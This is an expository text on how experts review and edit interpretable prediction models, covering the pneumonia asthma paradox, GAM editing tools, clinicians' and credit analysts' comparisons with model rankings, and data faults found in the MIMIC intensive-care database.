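Asthma looks protective only if p is above 50%. If p is exactly 50%, the rate is 10% and asthma seems to make no difference. If p is 30%, the rate is 12%, so asthma raises the estimated risk, as a doctor would expect, but by 2 points instead of 5. The full reversal, which is the famous version of this fault, is the easiest to notice, because an expert who checks only the direction of the effect would catch it but approve the 12% model.

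In the real data the reversal was milder than in the example. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the pneumonia records, from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. A history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be the average 10.9%, that means a risk of about 8.9%.

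Hospitals can't ethically withhold intensive care from asthma patients to find out how many would die without it, so experts have to use medical knowledge to correct the model.

### Reading the model curve by curve

The 2015 model was a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. Of these 14,199 patients, 1,542 died. The data included 46 features for each patient, taken from their medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays.

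| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 |

On this dataset, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. The additive model was therefore readable with little or no loss of accuracy here, as Rudin would expect. Some of its gain over logistic regression came from its curves. The logistic regression used bands drawn up by medical experts, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54. When the researchers gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

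The model has 56 terms, shown as a graph for each of the 46 features and a heat map for each of 10 pairs of features. A rise of one point on any graph multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The reviewer compares the shape of each graph with the shape expected from medical knowledge. Error bars, which come from retraining the model on 100 resamples of the data, show which details might be due to chance.

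Many of the graphs look as a doctor would expect. Risk climbs quickly as breathing speeds up from 28 to 60 breaths a minute, for example, and a fever above 41.5°C adds a full point or more. The asthma graph had the old reversal, and several others were odd too:

| Feature | Odd pattern | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| History of chest pain; chronic lung disease | Lower risk | Earlier or more aggressive treatment, as with asthma |
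| Blood urea nitrogen | Lower risk if nobody measured it | Doctors skip the test when a patient looks healthy |
| Heart rate | No patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute | The records give normal or unmeasured rates as 0 |
| Age 67 | Small jump in risk | Retirement, with changes in activity and insurance |
| Age 86 | Another jump | Doctors treat the very old differently, or chance |
| Age over 100 | Risk falls | Very few patients, or unusually hardy ones |

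An expert can edit the chest-pain graph if treatment explains the pattern. Editing can't repair the heart-rate graph, because the dataset doesn't distinguish a rate of 50 from a rate of 110. The urea pattern depends on doctors testing only some patients, so it could disappear if a hospital began testing everyone.

Most of these explanations are guesses, but some can be checked against more detailed records. In more recent data from intensive care units at a Boston hospital, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death peaks at moderately raised creatinine, between 3 and 5 mg/dL. It then falls, even though higher creatinine means worse kidney function. In the same records, the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. This makes treatment a much more credible explanation for the drop in risk, though the researchers say that only prospective studies could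 establish it.

They also wrote software that searches the curves for sudden jumps and for peaks followed by a fall. This could save a reviewer time with laboratory values. It is less useful for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, which has no peak, so a person still has to check the direction of its effect against medical knowledge.

Reviewing every curve becomes impractical for large models. The second model in the 2015 paper predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues presented the six terms that contributed most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, rather than reviewing every term. A doctor might find these informative but could easily miss a harmful pattern that affects a small group.

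### Editing the asthma curve, and why deleting the feature fails

The simplest fix is to set the asthma term to zero after training. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one barely changes the overall level of predicted risk.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients in the invented example have asthma. With the asthma term at zero and no other features, everyone gets the average risk of 9.5%. This is safer for asthma patients than 5% but still well below the 15% they would face under ordinary care. An expert who wanted the model to predict 15% for them and 10% for the others would have to make the asthma score higher by

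$$\ln\frac{0.15}{0.85} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.46$$

The 15% would have to be the expert's own estimate, since the records contain no asthma patients under ordinary care.

Caruana warns against deleting asthma from the data and retraining: "Must keep potentially offending features in model!" If asthma is missing, features correlated with it will take over its effect. Wheezing, for example, is one of the 46 features. Suppose that 700 of the asthma patients and 300 of the others wheeze, and that wheezing itself doesn't affect anyone's risk.

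| | With asthma | Without asthma | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheezing | 700 | 300 | 35 + 30 = 65 | 6.5% |
| No wheezing | 300 | 8,700 | 15 + 870 = 885 | 9.8% |

The retrained model now rates wheezing as protective. It still rates most asthma patients as safe to send home, and it now does the same for 300 wheezing patients without asthma, whose true risk is 10%. The deletion has also made the fault harder to recognise. If several features stood in for the deleted one, each might carry such a small part of the effect that no single graph would look wrong.

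If asthma stays in the training data, the model can assign the whole effect to asthma and leave the wheezing graph flat. The expert can then remove the effect by editing the asthma term. In real data, however, an effect is rarely confined to one feature. The chronic lung disease term may include part of asthma's effect even when both features are in the model, so an expert should look at related graphs together before editing any of them.

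### An editing tool for clinicians

Changing a curve used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool that lets a doctor select part of a curve and drag, flatten or delete it, replace it with a straight line, or force it to keep rising. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the edit affects. It also logs each change so that a later reviewer can see and undo it.

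The team used the tool on a model trained on the pneumonia data. After discussing the edits with a physician and two colleagues on a video call, a machine-learning researcher set the asthma term to zero. The researcher also smoothed the sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87, because patients just under 87 might miss care they needed.

The model's predicted risk fell for patients over 100, so they raised it to the level for slightly younger people. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the edited model wrongly classed two survivors as likely to die. The tool also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women.

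A small loss of accuracy is reassuring if an edit was meant to be minor, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether the edit was right. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a correct edit can lower the model's measured accuracy. In the asthma example, the edited model would predict a 15% risk of death for a group in which 5% died. Wang and colleagues therefore treat test accuracy as secondary and say that an edited model needs to be tested in its intended use.

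A physician on the team also edited a model, based on 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The estimated risk dipped at temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate the risk for children with those temperatures.

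The risk curve for fast breathing dipped in places where it should only have risen, so the physician made the smallest change that stopped it from falling. A straight line would also have removed the dips, but it would have erased a plateau at moderately fast breathing, which is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't have sepsis. The general rule that risk rises with breathing rate would not have been enough to choose between the two edits.

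### Doctors understand the curves but disagree about which to keep

The members of these editing teams knew the method well. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested twelve doctors at a German university hospital whose only introduction to the method was a ten-minute video. The model predicted deaths in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each doctor examined eight of its graphs, four showing a single feature and four showing a pair. Half of the graphs agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

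The doctors correctly answered 83% of yes-or-no questions about the graphs, such as whether risk was lowest at around 20 breaths a minute. Guessing would have got half of them right, so they would be expected to score about 83% if they knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. They typically rated their own understanding as "certain", which suggests some overconfidence.

The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each graph in the model, and they agreed barely more than chance would produce, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this to different standards. Some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only graphs that matched what they knew. The figure is imprecise because it comes from twelve doctors and eight graphs, but it suggests that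 two doctors editing the same model could produce quite different versions.

In a later study, a small team reviewed a full model together, which is closer to what a hospital would do. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, used 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on reasons for excluding a graph, then reviewed 85 graphs in four hours, or about three minutes each. They found problems in 33 and removed 18.

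The review's best result was finding a problem in the data that no one had raised before. Five graphs showed risk as a function of blood-clotting time, and the team noticed from the accompanying histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The old patterns would not hold for new patients, so the team removed all five graphs.

The team removed more graphs because nobody could interpret them than because they contradicted medical knowledge. The graphs nobody could interpret included all five pairwise terms. The model's AUC was 0.681 with the 80 single-feature graphs alone, fell to 0.646 when the developer added the pairs, and rose to 0.680 after the review, so removing the other 13 graphs made almost no difference to accuracy. The final model did about as well as a boosted-tree model with 1,423 features (0.665).

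The physicians also reported that they tended to make up explanations for a curve without clear evidence, and that the less they understood a curve, the more they trusted the algorithm to have found something useful. Either habit could lead a reviewer to accept a harmful pattern.

### When an expert "corrects" a true pattern

Experts who edit a model can remove true patterns as well as false ones. Both the 2015 and 2022 papers acknowledge that people who live past 100 may really be more resistant to pneumonia than 90-year-olds. Wang and colleagues still removed the fall in predicted risk, because there was no robust evidence for it and the physicians feared denying care to people who needed it.

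That seems a reasonable choice for 28 patients, but raising the estimated risk isn't always the cautious edit. Unnecessary admission exposes patients to the dangers of being in hospital and takes a bed that someone else may need. Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so the same doctors might edit a screening model to lower its risk estimates. An edit therefore reflects which error doctors think is worse, as well as what they believe about medicine.

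The same problem arises in lending. Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to use the tool on a model of loan repayment. The model rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought a model should not "punish people with no debt". Another participant would not edit it without asking finance experts, and one kept it.

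Two participants said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns at work because US lenders must give rejected applicants a reason, and "too little debt" would be hard to explain. After the edit, the lender's reasons are both plausible and faithful, because the model itself has changed, but its predictions may be worse. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Reviewers can see such an edit in the log but can't tell from the log whether it was justified. A bank or hospital could require evidence before each edit, like the evidence Lengerich and colleagues found for creatinine, and have a second expert review the log.

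### A visible formula can make a large mistake harder to notice

In all these cases, people reviewed a model before anyone used it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people who use it to judge one case at a time. The 3,800 participants were lay people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help.

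The main design had four versions of the model. It used either two features of a flat (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. All four versions predicted the same price for nearly every flat, so differences in people's answers came from the presentation. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

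The researchers chose the last flats in the test so that the model would overprice them. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. The researchers measured how far people's estimates differed from this inflated price.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of showing the formula on the three-bathroom flat |
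|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the flat was unusual | People corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. On ordinary flats, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat's odd layout. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, because the effect disappeared when people had already studied the flat for themselves or when a message pointed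 out the oddity.

The experiments don't establish that doctors would do the same, because they used a single pricing task and a doctor knows far more about asthma than most people know about Manhattan property. But a busy doctor can also overlook something unusual about a patient while reading a screen full of numbers, and the FDA's exemption relies on the doctor's review at that moment.

The experiments cast less doubt on reviewing a model in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the trap flats by reading the formula and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. To help people who use a model, they suggest automatically warning them about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. A hospital could have experts study the curves before the model is released and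 use what they find to write the warnings that doctors see.

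## Experts' rankings compared with the model's, in credit insurance and intensive care

The doctors who edited the pneumonia and readmission models began by looking at the models' curves, and those on the readmission team admitted that they sometimes made up explanations for shapes they didn't understand. A reviewer can reduce this risk by collecting the experts' judgements separately, comparing them with the model, and investigating the largest differences.

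Researchers have compared models' rankings with those of credit analysts, who weighed individual features, and intensive-care clinicians, who judged groups of patients. The comparison with clinicians took more preparation, but it revealed two faults in a widely used medical dataset.

### Four credit analysts with 100 points each

In *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021) trained a boosted tree ensemble to predict which companies will default within a year. They used 138,419 records, mainly on French companies, from Tinubu Square, a French firm that works with credit insurers and sells opinions on whether companies are likely to default. They trained and tested their models on data from 2004 to 2012 and kept data from 2013 to 2018 for a final check.

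The model uses the same ten features as Tinubu's own scorecard. Four of the firm's analysts each independently divided 100 points among these features according to how much they matter in rating a company.

| Feature | Definition | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Analyst 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second liquidity ratio | Cash and liquid assets ÷ sales | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | **90** |
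| First solvency ratio | Net worth ÷ total assets | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 | **80** |
| Second solvency ratio | Financial debt ÷ gross income | 5 | 10 | 25 | 15 | **55** |
| Second profitability measure | Net income | 10 | 30 | 5 | 10 | **55** |
| First liquidity ratio | Current assets ÷ current liabilities | 15 | 10 | 15 | 5 | **45** |
| Sales evolution | Change in sales since last year | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | **19** |
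| Country | Where the company is based | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | **19** |
| Time in business | Years since incorporation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | **17** |
| First profitability ratio | Working capital ÷ sales | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **15** |
| Third profitability ratio | Gross income ÷ total assets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | **5** |

The table here corrects a misprint in the published version, which lists analyst 3's entry for the second liquidity ratio as 30. With that entry, the analyst's points would total 110 and the row would total 100 instead of the printed 90.

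The model's ranking, by average absolute SHAP value, was very different from the analysts'. Its top feature was the third profitability ratio, which got 5 of the analysts' 400 points. Time in business and location also contributed a lot to the model's predictions, but got only 17 and 19 points. The analysts gave 270 points to the four liquidity and solvency ratios. Only the first solvency ratio was important in both rankings.

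El-Qadi and colleagues conclude that the model captures a company's long-term abilities while the analysts concentrate on the short term. Time in business fits that explanation, but the third profitability ratio uses a single year's income, so it does not seem to be a long-term measure.

The analysts also differed among themselves. One measure of agreement between two analysts is the number of points they share, which is the sum of the smaller of their two entries for each feature. Analysts 1 and 2 share 65 of their 100 points. The six pairs share between 60 and 80 points, with an average of 71. A person who knew nothing about credit and gave every feature 10 points would share an average of 65 with these analysts, only 6 points fewer.

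The four analysts broadly agreed on the order of the features, but less on how many points each should get. Analyst 2 gave net income 30 points, for example, and analyst 3 gave it 5. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 if they are all identical, comes to about 0.73 after allowing for ties. Four people ranking at random would average 0.25.

Even this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the four analysts worked for different firms. Because they share an employer, the researchers expected them to use similar criteria. Tinubu's *What AI can offer Credit Insurers* describes short-term indicators as increasingly important, so the analysts' preference for liquidity may partly reflect the firm's general view.

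### Why the gap doesn't show who is right

Several features overlap, so the model and the analysts may be using the same information under different names. Suppose a company has assets of €10 million, debts of €2 million and gross income of €1 million. Its third profitability ratio (income divided by assets) is 0.10, and its second solvency ratio (debts divided by income) is 2. If its income halves, the profitability ratio falls to 0.05 and the solvency ratio rises to 4. An analyst who watches the solvency ratio will notice the trouble without looking at the profitability ratio. A tree ensemble can split on either ratio, and SHAP will assign importance to whichever ones the ensemble used.

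Grouping related features makes the disagreement look smaller. The analysts gave 135 points each to liquidity and solvency, 75 to profitability (almost a fifth of the total, mostly through net income) and 55 to everything else. A fairer comparison would add up each company's SHAP values within these groups before ranking the groups.

The analysts may also have been thinking of larger companies, since they generally assess a company themselves only if it wants a relatively large amount of credit. The model learned from companies of all sizes. A ratio that helps identify failing small firms might be of little use for large ones, so both rankings could be right.

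The difference may also come from how default is defined. The model's target comes from the field "Out of business", which the researchers treat as a record of default. If some of these companies closed voluntarily and paid their debts, low profits could predict the label better than a shortage of cash. The analysts would then be right about credit risk, while the model's ranking would be right for a label that also includes voluntary closures.

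The model was also weak. On the 2013–2018 data, its AUC was 0.7466, only slightly better than logistic regression's 0.7292. It identified 15% of the companies that defaulted (its recall), and about 1% of the companies it flagged went on to default (its precision).

The default rate in those years was about 0.36%, or around 360 in every 100,000 companies. Out of 100,000 companies, the model would flag about 4,500, catching 55 of the defaults and missing the other 305. The companies it flagged were more than three times as likely to default as the average company, so it did better than chance, but it is a poor guide to what makes companies fail.

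The model was also trained partly on synthetic defaults. Only about 1% of companies in the original training data defaulted, and models trained on those data predicted no defaults. The researchers therefore created synthetic defaults by blending the figures of real ones, until there was one default for every two companies that did not default. The SHAP ranking describes a model trained on this altered data.

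The study did not test the analysts' weights separately. It uses Tinubu's scorecard, which is meant to capture their expertise, as the standard for comparison, but does not report how well the scorecard predicts defaults. The scorecard gives British companies better grades than similar companies elsewhere, and the boosted model independently learned to rate them as safer. Yet the analysts gave country less than 5% of their points. Experts' accounts of what they use may therefore differ from what their own firm's system uses.

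It makes sense to check that the model's ranking is stable before investigating why it differs from the experts' ranking. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes measuring how much SHAP rankings change when the data change slightly, and finds that good predictions alone do not make a model reliable.

A second check is whether other kinds of model produce a similar ranking. In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk*, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees had the same six features at the top. The two tree models' full rankings correlated with the logistic regression's at 0.71 and 0.77, where 1 means the same order. If Tinubu's logistic regression ranked the third profitability ratio near the bottom, the disagreement with the analysts would probably reflect how the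 boosted trees work more than how companies behave.

Researchers can also test the explanation method on artificial data. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* generates datasets in which the researchers choose the important features in advance, then compares the explanations with those choices. This can show that SHAP works properly on such data, but not whether a pattern in real company accounts is genuine.

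### Asking clinicians about groups of patients

A feature's overall importance is awkward to ask an expert about, because it depends on the other features and on who is in the data. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues asked clinicians the more concrete question of whether the patients in a described group were more or less likely to die than the average patient.

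The groups came from RuleFit, a method published in 2008 that turns a tree ensemble into a list of rules. It first trains many small boosted trees. Each path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "age over 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". A lasso regression then keeps the most useful rules and gives each one a weight. The score for a patient is

$$c_0 + \sum_k c_k r_k$$

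where r_k is 1 if the patient meets every condition of rule k and 0 otherwise, and c_k is the rule's weight. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend RuleFit to researchers who want if-then logic like that of a diagnostic flowchart, but warn that its rules can capture spurious patterns.

The data came from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The first release the team used covers 2001 to 2008 and provided 24,508 cases. RuleFit used 17 inputs, mostly the worst measurement in a patient's first 24 hours, to produce 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. RuleFit's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients who died and on those who survived, was 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest.

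Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, rated the 126 groups. For each group, they saw the typical value and range of each measurement next to the figures for all patients. They then chose one of five answers about the group's risk, from "highly decrease" to "highly increase." They did not see how many patients in the group had died, so they couldn't adjust their answers to match. This took an average of 41 minutes, or about 20 seconds per group.

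The researchers then ranked the rules twice from lowest to highest risk, once by the actual death rate in the group and once by the clinicians' average rating. The measure of disagreement is

$$\Delta_k = \text{rank by death rate} - \text{rank by clinicians}$$

If clinicians rank a group 90th for risk and its death rate ranks it 41st, the difference is 41 − 90 = −49, which means they consider the group much more dangerous than its recorded death rate suggests. (The paper's table of results uses this order, although its methods section gives the reverse.) Ranks make the two scales comparable, but they hide the size of the difference in risk. If many groups have similar death rates, a gap of 40 places may amount to only a few percentage points.

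The clinicians did well overall. When the researchers sorted the rules into five bands by the clinicians' ratings, the average death rate rose from each band to the next. The researchers then examined the 12 rules with the largest gaps between the clinicians' ranking and the model's, six in each direction.

### The faults behind the largest gaps

One of these groups had a fast heart rate, low urea, good oxygen levels and a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Clinicians ranked the group's risk 43 places higher than its rank in the records. A very low coma score normally means that a patient is gravely ill, but the database also gave the lowest possible score to intubated patients (those with a breathing tube), because staff can't assess their responsiveness properly.

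The maintainers of the database confirmed this. Using a later release that recorded intubation, Gennatas and colleagues found that 28% of the 1,236 patients with a low score and no tube died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. The combined death rate was about 20%, because there were five times as many intubated patients. The clinicians were right about unresponsive patients, but most of the patients with low scores had them because they were intubated.

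The second fault involved the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they are breathing. A higher ratio means healthier lungs. Clinicians therefore rated groups with high ratios as low risk, but more of these patients had died than the clinicians expected.

The reason was that the ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled these gaps with the average, 332.6. Two of the disputed rules required ratios just above this average, with cutoffs of 336.7 and 342.3, so only patients whose ratio had been measured could meet them. About 60% of patients with a measurement were intubated, compared with 6% of those without one.

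| Patients with an oxygen ratio above 336.7 | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Not intubated | 4.6% |
| Intubated | 13% |
| Both, if 60% are intubated | 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 4.6 ≈ 10% |

The 4.6% matches what the clinicians expected. The rule had in effect picked out intubated patients, though intubation was not among its inputs. The researchers confirmed that a model could infer intubation from the other measurements by predicting it with 97% accuracy.

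Comparing feature rankings, as was done at Tinubu, would not have revealed this fault, which became visible only when the clinicians judged specific ranges of values. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature both in a random forest trained to predict deaths and in one trained to predict the clinicians' answers. But the clinicians were thinking about the lungs, while the model was using the ratio as a sign of intubation.

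This fault could affect much more than one model. MIMIC had over ten thousand citations by December 2018, and many common intensive-care scores use the same measurements.

In other cases the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They underestimated the danger of high blood urea and high bilirubin in four groups, though earlier studies had linked both to higher mortality. They also ranked two groups of patients aged about 74 and over, who were responsive and had no sign of kidney trouble, as much riskier than the records showed. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that clinicians overestimate the risk of old age in patients otherwise in fairly good condition.

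The conclusion about age is less secure than the one about urea. In both groups, the typical oxygen ratio is exactly the filled-in value of 332.6, so many of these patients probably had no measurement and no breathing tube, which the clinicians couldn't see. Hospitals may also be less likely to send the frailest old people to intensive care, so those admitted could be unusually fit. The clinicians may have been right about old people in general and wrong only about this group.

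### Penalising the rules that clinicians dispute

The researchers also used the disagreements to change the model automatically. In the general version of their method, training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_k \frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k}\,|c_k|$$

where s_k is the spread of the clinicians' answers on rule k. The second term makes it costly to give weight to a disputed rule. Suppose a rule has a gap of 40 places. If the clinicians' answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty factor is 80. If they disagree more among themselves, with a standard deviation of 1, it falls to 40. The setting λ controls how far the model trusts the clinicians. At zero it ignores them, and at a very high value it keeps only rules with no gap at all.

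Their main test used a simpler version that just dropped the most disputed rules. They trained models on the 2001–2008 records and tested them in three ways:

| Test data | Effect of dropping the most disputed rules |
|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the same records | AUC fell |
| The same patients after the database team had recoded some measurements | AUC rose |
| New patients from 2008 to 2012 | AUC rose |

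Removing the disputed rules lowered the AUC on the original records because RuleFit had chosen those rules for their ability to predict that kind of data. It raised the AUC on the newer records because some of the disputed patterns no longer held. But when the researchers removed too many rules, keeping only the 53 on which clinicians and records agreed best, performance on the newer records fell.

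Models without the more disputed rules also needed less data, reaching their best performance with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models that used every rule. With 6,400 training patients, they still had a significantly higher AUC (p = 0.001). However, dropping the rules brought no benefit when the team both trained and tested on the newer release. The clinicians' knowledge helped when the data changed after training.

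These results come from a single hospital, and one of the two newer test sets contains the same patients as the training data. The researchers had no independent data for deciding how many rules to drop. They say a proper application would need separate training, validation and test sets, ideally from different institutions.

The penalty also applies whenever experts and the model disagree, even if the model is right. It would weaken the oxygen rules, which depended on a fault in the data, but also the urea and bilirubin rules, which the medical literature supports. A hospital that has found the intubation problem can do better by recording intubation as a separate input and marking missing oxygen values as missing. The penalty is more useful for disputed rules that nobody has time to investigate.

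### Newer studies in children's intensive care and in Guangzhou

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 1,092 children on ventilators in two California hospitals. The model predicts whether staff will successfully remove a child's breathing tube within 12 hours. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules, taking a median of about 20 minutes. The researchers trained the model on data from one hospital's unit and also tested it on data from the other's.

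| Model | AUC, same unit | AUC, other unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Without the 3 most disputed | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Without the 7 most disputed | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| Without the 11 most disputed | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The results resemble those in Boston, with a small loss in the original unit and a small gain in the other. The largest gain, 0.007, was statistically significant, but the researchers consider it unlikely to matter clinically. They had no extra data for choosing how many rules to drop, so they reported all the versions.

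The experts and the model disagreed most about children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of these children had the tube successfully removed, so the model ranked them the least likely to succeed of all 46 groups. The experts ranked them 43rd, among the most likely to succeed. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the survey confused the experts, who may have imagined a child whom doctors already considered ready after 12 hours, when the rule specified only how long the tube had been in. But the model was wrong too, as the success rate for this group was 20% in new patients from the same unit and 40% in the other unit.

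Agreement between the experts and the model is also hard to interpret in this study. The researchers say that their model mostly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube, because a child whose tube stays in counts as a failure even if they could have breathed without it. The experts may have agreed with the model simply because they recognised their colleagues' habits.

A hospital in Guangzhou removed rules more cautiously. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, started with 389 rules that predict dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen within three hours. Three experts scored each rule from 1 to 3 for how well it fitted clinical knowledge. The team dropped a rule for getting the lowest expert score only if it was also in the least accurate third. After this and other exclusions, 180 rules remained, and a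 panel of 15 experts then revised the rules' conditions.

On Boston patients, the final system had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best version of the original random forest. (F1 combines the share of events a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.) The final system caught 1,045 of the 2,529 events, slightly fewer than the forest's 1,109, and its median warning time was 20 minutes instead of 40. The team readjusted the rules' thresholds after the experts' changes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the experts. Clinicians also helped decide which episodes counted as events, which may have favoured rules that clinicians find sensible.

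Rejecting only rules that have both a poor expert score and poor accuracy keeps surprising rules that may be real discoveries. But it would also have kept the pneumonia project's asthma rule, which was accurate in the records.

### Telling a data fault from a discovery or an expert's mistake

A reviewer can start by checking how the hospital or lender recorded the values. Both faults in the Boston data were found by asking what a low coma score or an average oxygen ratio meant in the database. The reviewer can then split the disputed group by the suspected cause. If the experts' expectation holds in one part, as it did for patients without a breathing tube, the fault is probably in the data.

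If the data seem to have been recorded correctly, the best test is new data from somewhere with different equipment and practices. A pattern that disappears elsewhere, like the zero success rate after 12 hours on a ventilator, was probably due to chance or local practice.

A pattern that persists is more likely to be true, but it may still depend on treatment, as the asthma pattern did. The reviewer also has to ask whether the group gets different care.

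If treatment doesn't explain the pattern either, the experts were probably wrong about it. The San Francisco clinicians, for example, underestimated the danger of high urea, which published studies had already established. If no studies have reported the pattern, it may be a discovery, and the hospital should look for further evidence before relying on it.

Showing the experts the result is also worthwhile, because they may have misunderstood the question or may know something about the group that isn't in the records. This should happen after they have given their first answers, which are useful only if formed without the model's help.

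Tinubu could run most of these checks on its third profitability ratio. It could first find out what "Out of business" covers and which companies are missing from the data. The researchers kept only companies with complete figures, and by 2012 working capital was missing from 69% of records. Tinubu could then retrain the model without the ratio to see whether the other features make up for it, and recalculate the SHAP ranking for companies seeking large amounts of credit. Finally, it could turn the analysts' points into a simple score and compare its predictions with the model's on defaults from later years.

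## Clinicians judging SHAP plots, and an experiment on transfusion advice

The San Francisco clinicians judged each group of patients before anyone told them how many had died. Researchers presenting a new clinical model usually do a less demanding check, in which they rank the model's features by average absolute SHAP value and report that the top ones match the medical literature. Some also show the SHAP plots to a few doctors and ask what they think.

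### How often anyone checks

In 2024, Salih and colleagues reviewed 213 cardiology studies that used explanation methods. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% of those studies did not validate their explanations, 37% only compared them with the literature, 11% (about 23 studies) involved clinical experts, and 11% used statistical or similar tests. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites the same review and attributes the low number of studies involving clinicians to the time and cost required.

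In surgery, many studies had no explanations to check. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies published between 2013 and June 2023. Only 56 used an explanation method, and 26 of those used SHAP. The review does not report how many teams tested their explanations. Of the 93 studies that filled in missing values, 45 used a simple statistic such as the average, which can make feature rankings misleading. The same practice produced the false oxygen-ratio pattern in the Boston data.

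A model's top-ranked features can easily match the literature, because researchers often choose inputs that earlier studies linked to the outcome. If all 15 inputs are known risk factors, any five of them will look right at the top of the ranking.

### What small panels measure

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built a model that classifies heartbeats as normal or abnormal from 40 features of a heart tracing. Its top feature was QRS duration, the width of the main spike in each beat, which cardiologists also examine early. From the top three features, they conclude that the model "has not learned spurious correlations".

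That doesn't follow. The researchers had supplied QRS duration and similar measurements because cardiologists use them, so it is not surprising that some ranked highest. The paper's tests on recordings from two other datasets are better evidence. The model's AUC was 0.940 and 0.915 on those, compared with 0.985 on the original data. A pattern peculiar to the original recordings would probably not have worked on the others.

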